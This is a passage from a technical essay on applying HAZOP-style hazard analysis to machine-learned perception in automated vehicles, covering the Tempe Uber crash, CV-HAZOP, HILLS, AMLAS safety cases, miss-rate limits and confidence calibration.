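| Consequence on an A road or in town | The car may drive across oncoming lanes and collide with something |
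| Causes | Malfunctioning camera; incorrect interpretation of camera data; camera data out of range; environmental factors that obscure the markings |

The half of the row that runs from deviation to consequence is easy to follow and would be familiar to a process engineer. If the system overlooks a marking, it misjudges where the lane is, and the car steers accordingly. The error is more dangerous on an ordinary road than on a motorway because the next lane may contain oncoming traffic.

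The table has no safeguards column. The method includes a column for derived safety requirements, which are changes meant to make the causes less likely or the consequences less severe, but Molloy and McDermid omit it from the printed tables and discuss a few requirements in the text. For a radar that reports a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, they propose that the system detect and reject the value, since that vehicle would have to be behind the radar or inside the car. This check works whatever the cause of the wrong value. A similar check would not catch most missed lane markings, because a road could have fewer markings.

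### "Late" and "intermittent" in Tempe

A single image cannot show a "late" or "intermittent" deviation, so Molloy and McDermid illustrate both with the crash of March 18, 2018, in which an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. They write that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which they class as a late deviation.

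The official investigation contradicts this detail. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
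|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
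| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

"Late" still fits if the parameter is the prediction that Herzberg would be in the car's way. The detection itself is hard to call late, since the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. "Other than" better describes her classification, because every label was wrong. A team that wrote only "pedestrian detection" as the parameter could easily have confused detection, classification and prediction. Molloy and McDermid's camera tables have no rows for "early" or "late", which appear only in their radar tables for emergency braking and collision warning.

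"Intermittent" is the more useful guideword here. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was walking across the road. It repeatedly treated her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. The danger came from the label changes combined with the rule of ignoring her earlier positions after each change.

This is a good argument for treating wrong outputs as deviations. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search limited to broken parts would have found nothing. A HAZOP team could have asked what the software does when an object's label keeps changing, and it might have found the rule without knowing why the classifier was so unstable. This is easier to say after the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

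The wrong outputs were also only part of the accident. Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors. A row that traces the changing label to the collision would also have to include the braking rule and the operator.

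### The same cause in every row

The causes column is much weaker than the consequences column. The totals below are for the 26 deviations in the camera tables, with causes that differ only slightly in wording counted as the same.

| Cause | Deviations for which it appears |
|---|---|
| Incorrect interpretation of camera data | 26 |
| Camera data value out of range | 26 |
| Malfunctioning camera unit | 22 |
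| Environmental factors | 14 |
| Conflict between sensor data and internal data | 12 |
| Camera data ignored or discarded | 4 |
| Malfunctioning internal data sources | 3 |

Some of this variation is informative. The four deviations without a camera malfunction all involve extra or mistaken lane markings or drivable areas, presumably because a broken camera is more likely to hide a marking than to add a false one. Other differences are harder to justify. For example, none of the ten deviations for lane curvature includes environmental factors, although snow that hides the markings would presumably hide the bend too.

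The most important entry for a learned component, "incorrect interpretation of camera data", appears throughout. An engineer can learn from it that the deviation can occur even when the camera works, so better lens maintenance would not be enough. But the engineer can't learn from it which images the system misinterprets, whether more training data would help, or what to change. In many rows it only repeats the deviation in other words, since a system that fails to recognise a visible lane marking has by definition interpreted the image incorrectly.

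At T2, "valve failure" named a particular part, so the team could propose a second valve in parallel. But an engineer could copy "incorrect interpretation" into the row for any wrong output of any vision system without looking at the system.

Molloy and McDermid analysed a general function rather than a particular product. They recommend applying the method once the designers have chosen the sensors and the structure of the learned model, and a team analysing a real network could be more specific than they were. Their text is more useful than their tables. It divides the uncertainty of a learned model into three sources: how well the model fits, the quality of its input, and whether people use it outside its intended scope. For the pedestrian detector, a miss in heavy rain could belong under input quality, and a miss in a country with very different streets could belong under scope. This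 would at least suggest different remedies for the two misses. An ordinary miss in good light would still belong under model fit, which gives the team little more guidance than it had before.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five limitations of neural networks rather than from guidewords. The limitations are lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. The paper derives a hazard from each. Lack of generalisation, for example, leads to a failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions and then to a collision. The paper also distinguishes limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased or badly labelled data, from those that come from the "nature" of the network. Better data or training can often fix the first group but not the second. These limitations are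 more informative than "incorrect interpretation", but lack of generalisation is still broad enough to explain a large share of all missed pedestrians.

Another response is to analyse deviations without identifying their causes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a framework that inserts perception errors into simulated drives and measures their effect on the vehicle, regardless of which sensor or algorithm might have produced them. This seems a sound way to check the consequences column. Engineers can discover that the car copes when detection of a pedestrian flickers but not when it drops out for a full second, and design a safeguard for the second case. Like the temperature sensor on the refinery furnace, such a safeguard would work whatever the cause, but it wouldn't help the developers prevent the errors.

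### Guidewords for the scene

A team can find more specific causes if it applies guidewords to the scene in front of the camera. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) to plan test images for computer vision, seven years before Molloy and McDermid's method.

They follow information from the scene to the program that interprets it. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects and reaches the camera. They divide this path into seven "locations": light sources, the medium, individual objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost along the way, and they assign each hazard to the location where it first occurs.

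Each location has its own parameters, 52 in total. Those for the medium, for example, include its transparency and the particles in it. Zendel and colleagues combined each parameter with the seven basic guidewords and ten more for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower". This gave 884 combinations. Some were meaningless and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on it.

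Three simplified entries show how specific the results are:

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, texture | No | The object has a uniform surface | No reliable way to match points between two images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |

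For the pedestrian detector, combining "less" with light intensity might suggest a street at dusk, and combining "in front of" with position might suggest a child behind a parked car. A tester can photograph both scenes, which is not possible for "incorrect interpretation of camera data".

Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in two images taken side by side. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test data alone. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three public collections of test images and found 34 in Middlebury 2006, 57 in Middlebury 2014 and 76 in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards, so an algorithm could have a low error rate on it without being tested on the other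 213.

The experts also outlined the hazardous areas in the images so that Zendel and colleagues could check whether algorithms did worse there. They ran six stereo algorithms on the three collections and compared the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines with the share in the whole image. The share was higher inside the outlines in all 18 cases, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size in random places had error rates similar to those of whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic because it had reference measurements for only about 37% of the pixels in its marked areas.

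This is decent evidence that experts with the checklist can recognise difficult parts of an image. It is weaker evidence for the HAZOP itself, since Zendel and colleagues did not compare these experts with others who worked without guidewords. The six algorithms also followed explicit rules and were not learned components. Zendel and colleagues later tested nine algorithms in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017) and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. They claim that the method suits practically all vision algorithms and can help developers put together training data for machine learning. The checklist has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

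For a learned detector, the scene-based rows would describe conditions that make errors more common. Dusk does not make the detector miss every pedestrian, just as a uniform surface did not make the stereo algorithms wrong about every pixel. A row about a specific scene therefore still describes an error rate for that scene.

### Objections and the return of the rate

Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that their findings are obvious and that competent designers would notice these problems anyway. They reply that the analysis would then at least confirm that a component suits its purpose, and that malfunctions in cars already on the road show that designers do not catch everything. Neither point shows that their tables would catch what designers miss. They were applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback.

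There is still little independent evidence. Hazard analyses from 2025 and 2026 use some of the same ideas, such as adapted guidewords and a division into false positives and false negatives, but they do not test York's tables or the CV-HAZOP checklist against an alternative. Chambers (2025), in slides from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, still lists HAZOP among the traditional methods that may not adequately address the risks of AI.

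A second limitation is that the effect of a deviation depends on what the vehicle is doing. In adaptive cruise control, underestimating the relative speed of the car ahead has different effects when the vehicle is pulling away from a standstill than when it is holding a steady speed. Molloy and McDermid say their tables need another column for operating modes. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) illustrates this approach, although it follows an earlier procedure rather than theirs. It uses the guidewords "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent" to derive eight hazards for depot vehicles. It then assesses the risk separately for speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and for areas with and without restrictions on pedestrians.

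Adding columns makes the analysis more work, and Molloy and McDermid admit the risk of a "combinatorial explosion". They think manufacturers could share one analysis of common functions and add only what is new in their own vehicles. Aircraft makers already do this with lists of known hazards. For example, the Airbus A380 has steerable landing gear, so its engineers would have to add landing with the wheels pointing in the wrong direction to the list.

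They leave common-mode failures, in which one problem disables several functions at once, for further study. This is a substantial omission for a camera system, because a single misread image can affect several of the 26 rows.

An analysis that starts with a single wrong output can still end with a limit on how often that output may occur. At the level of the whole vehicle, Molloy and McDermid consider "commission", where a function acts when it should not, as when the emergency brakes come on with nothing ahead. They expect this to lead to a requirement for the perception system that specifies an acceptable likelihood of false positives. Such a requirement is sensible, since no developer could promise that a detector will never report a phantom pedestrian.

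In the radar tables for emergency braking and collision warning, the hazard column for "intermittent" includes a false positive rate so high that the driver loses trust in the system and ignores it. A single unnecessary warning is unlikely to have this effect, but one on every journey might. The hazard is the frequency of the errors, but the table has no row in which that frequency is the deviation.

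## Can an error rate itself be treated as a deviation?

A HAZOP team could include error frequency in its table by treating accuracy as a parameter, like the flow in a pipe. Combining it with the guideword "less" gives the deviation "less accuracy than required". The table would then have a row for the pedestrian detector's miss rate, alongside or instead of the rows for different kinds of wrong output.

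Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) come close to this in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, with a method they call HILLS. They apply it to an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. The vehicle's camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, and the vehicle uses YOLO's detections to plan its path.

### Low accuracy in the HILLS tables

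Qi and colleagues think such a system is too complex for a single HAZOP, so they divide it into three levels and examine each separately.

| Level | Some of its nodes | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No action: the vehicle follows an erratic path because the camera sends no data |
| ML lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, choice of training settings, deployment | Wrong label: the model's accuracy is low |
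| Inner ML | Feature extraction, object detection | Imprecise extraction: the model gives wrong outputs because it has too few layers |

Most nodes at the lifecycle level are steps in making the model, so a deviation there is often a mistake a developer made long before the vehicle entered the water. Qi and colleagues call the result a "latent hazard" because it can't cause an accident directly. They record deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data, separately as threats.

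They also change the guidewords. At the lifecycle level, "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The new guidewords are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). "Perturbed" is a useful addition, since none of the standard guidewords would make a team think of an attacker. "Wrong" is less useful because a team learns from it only that there may be a mistake.

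Low accuracy appears in the rows for labelling:

| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Users make mistakes in labelling | Keep accuracy or reliability for critical objects above X; check the labels |
| Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | The data are incomplete | Keep accuracy or reliability for critical objects above X; check the labels |

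In these rows, the deviation is the bad label and low accuracy is its consequence. This works well for labelling mistakes, because somebody can find a wrong label and correct it. Qi and colleagues also mention polluted data and too little training as reasons for low accuracy, but in all of these cases somebody has done something wrong or left something out. The rows don't cover a detector that still misses pedestrians after its developers have checked every label, perhaps because some frames with and without pedestrians look too similar.

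The first mitigation, keeping accuracy above X, is also odd. It only states the opposite of the deviation, low accuracy, so it is a requirement rather than a safeguard, as "keep the flow high enough" would be for a cooling line. Qi and colleagues also do not give X a value. Checking the labels, by contrast, is a specific action that a person can take.

### Linking the levels

A bad label matters only if it eventually affects the vehicle, so Qi and colleagues look for ways to connect entries at different levels. They first suggest checking for shared guidewords. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level both contain "no", so the team should consider whether they are causally related.

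This is a weak clue. "Wrong label" shares its guideword with "wrong value" at the system level, but the printed table attributes the wrong value to broken hardware or to conflicting or late information, and lists loss of communication as its consequence. Mislabelled training images have no obvious connection with those causes or that consequence. Qi and colleagues admit that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that the rule works only in the ideal case where the words match.

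Their second suggestion is a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows show which variables depend on which others. Each node with incoming arrows has a table of conditional probabilities. A small invented network for the pedestrian detector could have an arrow from "seriously faulty labels" to "miss rate above 2%". Suppose that experts put the chance of seriously faulty labels at 10%. They think the miss rate has a 60% chance of exceeding 2% if the labels are faulty and a 10% chance if they are not. Then:

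P(miss rate above 2%) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

If the developers then measure a miss rate above 2%, the chance that the labels are faulty rises from 10% to 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. That would be a good reason to check the labels, although they are still more likely to be fine.

The network fragment that Qi and colleagues print covers security threats, not low accuracy. They state that its probabilities are illustrative and that experts would have to supply real ones. They also suggest giving a threat with no incoming arrows a probability of 100%, which amounts to assuming that the attack happens. They say that how to use such a network in practice remains "an open challenge".

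Even with reliable numbers, the network would not contain the detector's error rate. The 15% in the example is the chance that the developers have produced a detector that misses pedestrians in more than 2% of the frames that contain them, not the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in the next frame. The network can treat the miss rate as a yes-or-no variable only because somebody has already chosen 2% as the limit.

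### What a 2% limit leaves out

Suppose the detector's developers require a miss rate of at most 2%. "More misses than 2%" then looks like an ordinary deviation, because the detector is either within the limit or beyond it. A detector at 1.9% shows no deviation, although it misses a pedestrian in 19 of every 1,000 frames that contain one. At 2.1% it would miss only two more per 1,000, but the analysis would include a row for the deviation, a search for its causes and perhaps an expensive action.

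"Less flow" also needs a threshold, but that threshold usually has a physical basis. Below a certain flow of cooling water, for example, a reactor's temperature begins to climb. Nothing comparable happens to the detector at 2%. If the harm is roughly proportional to the number of misses, a detector with a miss rate of 1.9% does 95% as much harm as one at 2%.

A row for excessive misses therefore covers only the misses beyond the limit. The analysis still has to cover those within the limit, either as single wrong outputs or by calculating how often they lead to a hazardous event.

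Developers may also find it hard to tell which side of the limit a detector is on. If they test it on 10,000 frames with pedestrians and it misses 190, the measured rate is 1.9%, but a 99% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.3%. To bring the top of that interval down to the 2% limit, they would need about 124,000 frames with the same measured rate. The frames would also have to be independent, which consecutive frames from one video are not. The developers have to specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval, and applying it to the upper end is safer.

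### Dangerous outputs that meet the requirement

A limit on errors has a further weakness, which is that an output can meet its requirement and still contribute to an accident. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, make this point by comparing each output with three different limits:

- The bounds on accuracy determine whether the output is close enough to the correct or optimal value to count as accurate.
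- The requirement determines whether an inaccurate output is still acceptable or has failed.
- The safety threshold determines whether the output can put the whole system into a hazardous state.

Suppose a lane-keeping system estimates its distance from the edge of the lane. Its estimates count as accurate if they are within 10 cm of the true distance, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 cm. On a narrow road, however, the car is in danger if the system overestimates the distance by more than 5 cm. These numbers are invented, but the combinations in the table come from Smith and colleagues.

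| Estimated distance | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm too short | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 cm too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 cm too long | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 cm too long | No | Yes | No |
| 30 cm too long | No | No | No |

A HAZOP team that looked only for departures from the requirement would find the 30 cm error. It would miss the 8 cm error, which counts as accurate, and the 15 cm error, although both are unsafe.

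Smith and colleagues use the term "hazard contribution modes" for the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard. They distinguish four modes, based on whether the output is accurate and whether it is consistent with what the developers saw when they validated the model.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance correctly, but from a lane marking that is no longer in force |
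| Expected with error | Errors from the sensor, its placement and the image processing make the lane edge seem too far away, and the car steers out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision when the rules of the air require it to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

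The aircraft in the third example was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Banking left is a legitimate way to avoid a collision in some situations, so the aircraft can earn a high reward for it. But if another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, its human pilot will bank right, as the rules require. If the learned aircraft banks left, both turn towards the same side and could collide, even though banking left was optimal according to the reward.

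One could object, I think largely correctly, that both "accurate" examples are just deviations from a better design intent. If the lane-keeping system's intent is "measure the distance from the current lane marking", then measuring from an old one is a clear case of "other than". A team that included the rules of the air in the aircraft's design intent would immediately see the left turn as a deviation. The examples mainly show how easily a specification for a learned component can leave something out, and a HAZOP relies on someone having already got the design intent right.

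The objection is much weaker for the pedestrian detector. Its developers knowingly accept a miss rate of up to 2%. Rewording the intent, for example as "detect every pedestrian", would make each miss a deviation, but no detector can meet that requirement.

This takes the argument further than Smith and colleagues do. Their limits apply to the size of an error in a single output, which they explicitly distinguish from classification accuracy, a frequency over many inputs. It is also unclear how their scheme would classify an ordinary miss by a detector with a known miss rate, because the developers expect some misses but not any particular one. Smith and colleagues classify the miss of the darkly dressed pedestrian as unexpected because the average validation results had suggested that the detector would perform well.

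They say engineers should derive the safety threshold from the limits of the whole system and then give the learned component an appropriate share. How to do this is outside the scope of their paper.

### Where a defensible limit could come from

The easiest way to set a limit is to base it on the model's measured performance. Developers who measure a miss rate of 2% can write "at most 2%" into the requirements, and the detector will meet that requirement. This makes the HAZOP row almost worthless, because it compares the detector with its own test results. Developers could still use the limit to detect that a later version is worse, but it gives them no reason to think that the first version was good enough.

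The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires more, and describes how to build a safety case for a learned component alongside the component itself. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AMLAS has six stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

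According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS are always about the model's performance and robustness. A limit on the miss rate would fit among these requirements. It would be part of the design intent before the HAZOP, so the team would not have to invent it in the meeting. But AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on how to arrive at such a requirement.

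*The missing link* discusses an example by Gauerhof and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AMLAS. They start from the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive requirements for the detector, one of which is to determine a pedestrian's position to within 50 cm. The car clearly needs to know where the pedestrian is, but the example gives no general method for deriving the detector requirements from the requirement to stop.

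The consultancy Adelard has also published templates for safety cases, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates call for performance requirements, such as an expected number of false positives, to have clearly stated measures and thresholds. The numbers have to be measurable for the model and meaningful in the risk assessment. A miss rate per frame is easy to measure, but it isn't meaningful in the risk assessment unless somebody can explain how it affects the risk.

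The templates require the risk to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety law. Under ALARP, engineers must adopt any measure that reduces the risk unless it is impracticable, for example because it costs too much for the benefit. For a learned component, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest considering additional network layers, combining several models, or more testing.

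This partly answers the problem of the detector at 1.9%. After meeting the limit, the developers would still have to ask whether they could reasonably get to 1.5%. A HAZOP row that records only whether the limit has been exceeded leaves out that question, so a team would have to add it.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are hard to obtain. Risk assessments usually express likelihood as failures over a period of time, whereas developers measure a model on a set of test data, and converting one into the other may be difficult. Sometimes only one kind of misclassification is dangerous. Their example claims, which they describe as rather speculative, include that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, and that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. They estimate about two crashes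 per million miles for conventional vehicles in the United States, so the second claim illustrates how little the available evidence can support rather than setting a target.

They also allow revising a requirement to make it "more realistic and achievable" if the model performs differently than expected, but warn that this may have wider effects on the system. Such a revision can be legitimate, for example if the vehicle also drives more slowly. Without such a change, the limit is again just what the model happened to achieve.

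### Working down from the crash

The most direct approach is to decide how often the vehicle may crash and derive the detector's limits from that. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes using hazard analysis to limit perceptual uncertainty in different driving situations, so that the risk of a crash stays reasonable. For pedestrian detection, the specification should cover factors such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden, and state the required detection range for each scenario.

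*The missing link*, by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, turns this into a formal safety-case template. It criticises Adelard's templates for including claims about both a detector's accuracy and a vehicle's crash rate without showing how the first affects the second. The new template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and treats it as a budget:

total limit ≥ allowance for hazards not covered + sum of allowances for each hazard

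The engineers first divide the budget among hazards, such as failing to brake for a stopped car. They then divide each hazard's allowance among contexts that affect perception, such as rain or poor light. They can reuse the CV-HAZOP checklist of difficult scenes to find these contexts, and can estimate how common they are from weather records or vehicle sales figures. Finally, they set a limit in each context on the errors that matter for that hazard.

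A limit derived in this way doesn't depend on which model the developers choose. When they retrain the model, they have to measure its error rates again, but the hazards and contexts stay the same. This makes it harder to adjust the requirements quietly to suit a disappointing model.

In the case study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its laser-based detector produces ten frames per second, and only a failure to detect the vehicle directly ahead counts as an error. The tracking software drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking lead to a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore treat 14 or more misses during an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames, as potentially hazardous.

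They measured the miss rate separately for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres, and for all others.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all frames | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a vehicle ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on the chance of 14 or more misses | About 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 485 |

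The last row assumes that the misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total bound after the two contexts are weighted by how common they are.

The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than elsewhere. The bound for crowds is high because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much worse rate. When the calculation uses the measured rates instead of the bounds, crowded scenes contribute less than 1% of the total. The sensible action is to collect more crowded test frames before trying to improve the detector. A single miss rate for all 1,546 frames would have been 5.2%, which would not have shown that crowds were almost untested.

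### Separate limits for the pedestrian detector

The same approach would help with the pedestrian detector. Its overall miss rate of 2% reflects the summer commuters' mix of 70% day, 20% dusk and 10% night frames. Suppose an analysis of vehicle hazards leads to the limits in the table below, which also average 2% over this mix. The developers then retrain the detector and compare the two versions.

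| Condition | Limit | Current detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Dusk | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Night | 9% | 12.5% | 14.9% |
| Average for commuters | 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Checking only the average shows no deviation in either version and makes the retrained one look better. Checking the separate limits shows that both versions fail at night and that retraining has made the night rate worse. For the winter delivery firm, which takes 40% of its frames at night, retraining would raise the average miss rate from 5.6% to 6.3%.

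Separate limits also make the deviation less dependent on how the vehicle is used. With only an average limit of 2%, the current detector would comply in a commuter's car but exceed the limit in a delivery van. With a limit for each condition, it exceeds the night limit in both vehicles.

Different kinds of error need their own limits. A miss within 20 metres of the car may be hazardous, while a miss much further away may be harmless. A detector could meet an average limit by becoming very good at finding distant pedestrians while still missing some of those directly in front of the car. False positives also need a separate limit, because developers could otherwise reduce misses by making the detector report pedestrians everywhere. A useful HAZOP row might therefore be "misses more than 9% of pedestrians' frames at night within stopping distance" rather than "low accuracy".

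A team can take this only so far, because each miss rate needs enough test frames for a reasonably narrow confidence interval, and three lighting conditions and two distance ranges already give six rates. The rarest combinations may be the most dangerous and will usually have the fewest frames. Engineers can sometimes deliberately collect more frames, as they could for crowded scenes, but not for a combination nobody has thought of.

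All these comparisons also rely on labelled test frames. Nobody labels the frames in a customer's car, so a team that records an excessive miss rate as a deviation needs another way to detect it on the road.

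## Can low confidence or falling performance be treated as a deviation?

The pedestrian detector gives every pedestrian it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1, and computing the score requires no labelled frames. This score looks more like a process variable than an error rate does, because each output has its own value and the car's software can read it during driving, much as an operator reads a flow meter. A HAZOP team could therefore add "confidence" to its parameters and apply the usual guidewords.

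### Guidewords for a confidence score

A detector usually proposes many boxes in each frame and gives each box a score. Suppose the car's software passes a box to the braking system only if the box scores at least 0.5. Some missed pedestrians will then have a box that scored too low, such as 0.4, and others will have no box at all.

| Guideword | Deviation | Can the car notice it while driving? |
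|---|---|---|
| No | A pedestrian gets no score, because the software has stalled or the network proposed no box | It can notice stalled software but not a missing box |
| Less | A pedestrian's box scores below 0.5 | It can read the low score but does not know that the box contains a pedestrian |
| More | A box gets a higher score than it deserves | No |
| Late | A pedestrian's score reaches 0.5 only when the car can no longer stop | Only afterwards, from recorded scores |

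"No" means a missing score here, not a score of zero.

Applying the guide word "less" to a pedestrian detector's confidence score gives the team a deviation it can act on. If the score for a box stays at 0.4 for ten consecutive frames, the car could slow down without knowing whether anyone is there. But the score has no fixed reference value. A reactor has a design temperature, whereas a confidence score should be high for a pedestrian in plain view and low for a lamp post. A team that treated every low score as a deviation would mostly record cases where the detector had correctly rejected objects such as lamp posts.

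"More" has a worse problem, because the team first has to explain what score a box deserves.

### More confidence than warranted

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated when its scores reflect the actual probability of being correct. About 80% of a calibrated detector's outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct, and 0.8 is still the proper score for the 20% or so that are wrong. A single wrong output with a high score therefore does not prove that the detector is overconfident. Engineers can detect overconfidence only by comparing a group of outputs with known correct answers.

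The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the developers check 1,000 of the detector's reports against labels, and all of them fall into three bins.

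| Scores | Reports | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All | 1,000 | | 800 | 0.80 | | 0.05 |

In the lowest bin, 65 reports were wrong, 20 more than the 45 expected from an average score of 0.55. The detector is clearly overconfident there, but nobody can say which 20 of the 65 errors are the extra ones.

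According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the choice of bins can affect ECE, and small test sets make it unreliable. Scores can also have a perfect ECE without being useful. In the example, 80% of all reports were correct, so replacing every score with 0.80 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the car could no longer tell a good report from a doubtful one. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. If every report has its bin's average score, the original scores get a Brier score of 0.127, which is better than the 0.160 for a constant 0.80.

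For a safety analysis of the pedestrian detector, the larger problem is that the ECE covers only the detector's reports. A pedestrian it never reports has no score, so doesn't enter the calculation.

### Calibration at night and under other shifts

The omission appears in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 street images from clear days, then tested them on 3,563 more clear images and on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. The table compares clear days with night for three of the detectors.

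| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | People detected, clear | People detected, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

Calibration got worse at night for Faster R-CNN and DETR. YOLO11m became slightly better calibrated, but the share of people it detected fell by a third. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low ECE of the YOLO detectors as a sign of reliable confidence. That is fair for the boxes these detectors report, but ECE doesn't account for the people they miss, so a HAZOP team that monitored only ECE would overlook YOLO11m's drop in detection at night.

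The two datasets differ in more than weather, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weather. DETR performed poorly even on clear days, so its figures may not represent a well-trained version.

Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, though on image classifiers, not detectors. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them after realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or images from another region. They also compared ways of correcting the models' confidence scores after training. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen using labelled data, before converting them to probabilities. Adding a small number of unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the correction made single models better calibrated under shift. But on five of the eight datasets, better calibration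 after the change tended to come with worse calibration before it.

A correction that suits the winter delivery firm could therefore make the scores less accurate for the summer commuters. Temperature scaling also doesn't change which class the model chooses, so a classifier makes the same number of mistakes as before. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that the standard methods assume the labelled data and the data in use have the same distribution, which makes temperature scaling hard to apply without labels from the new conditions.

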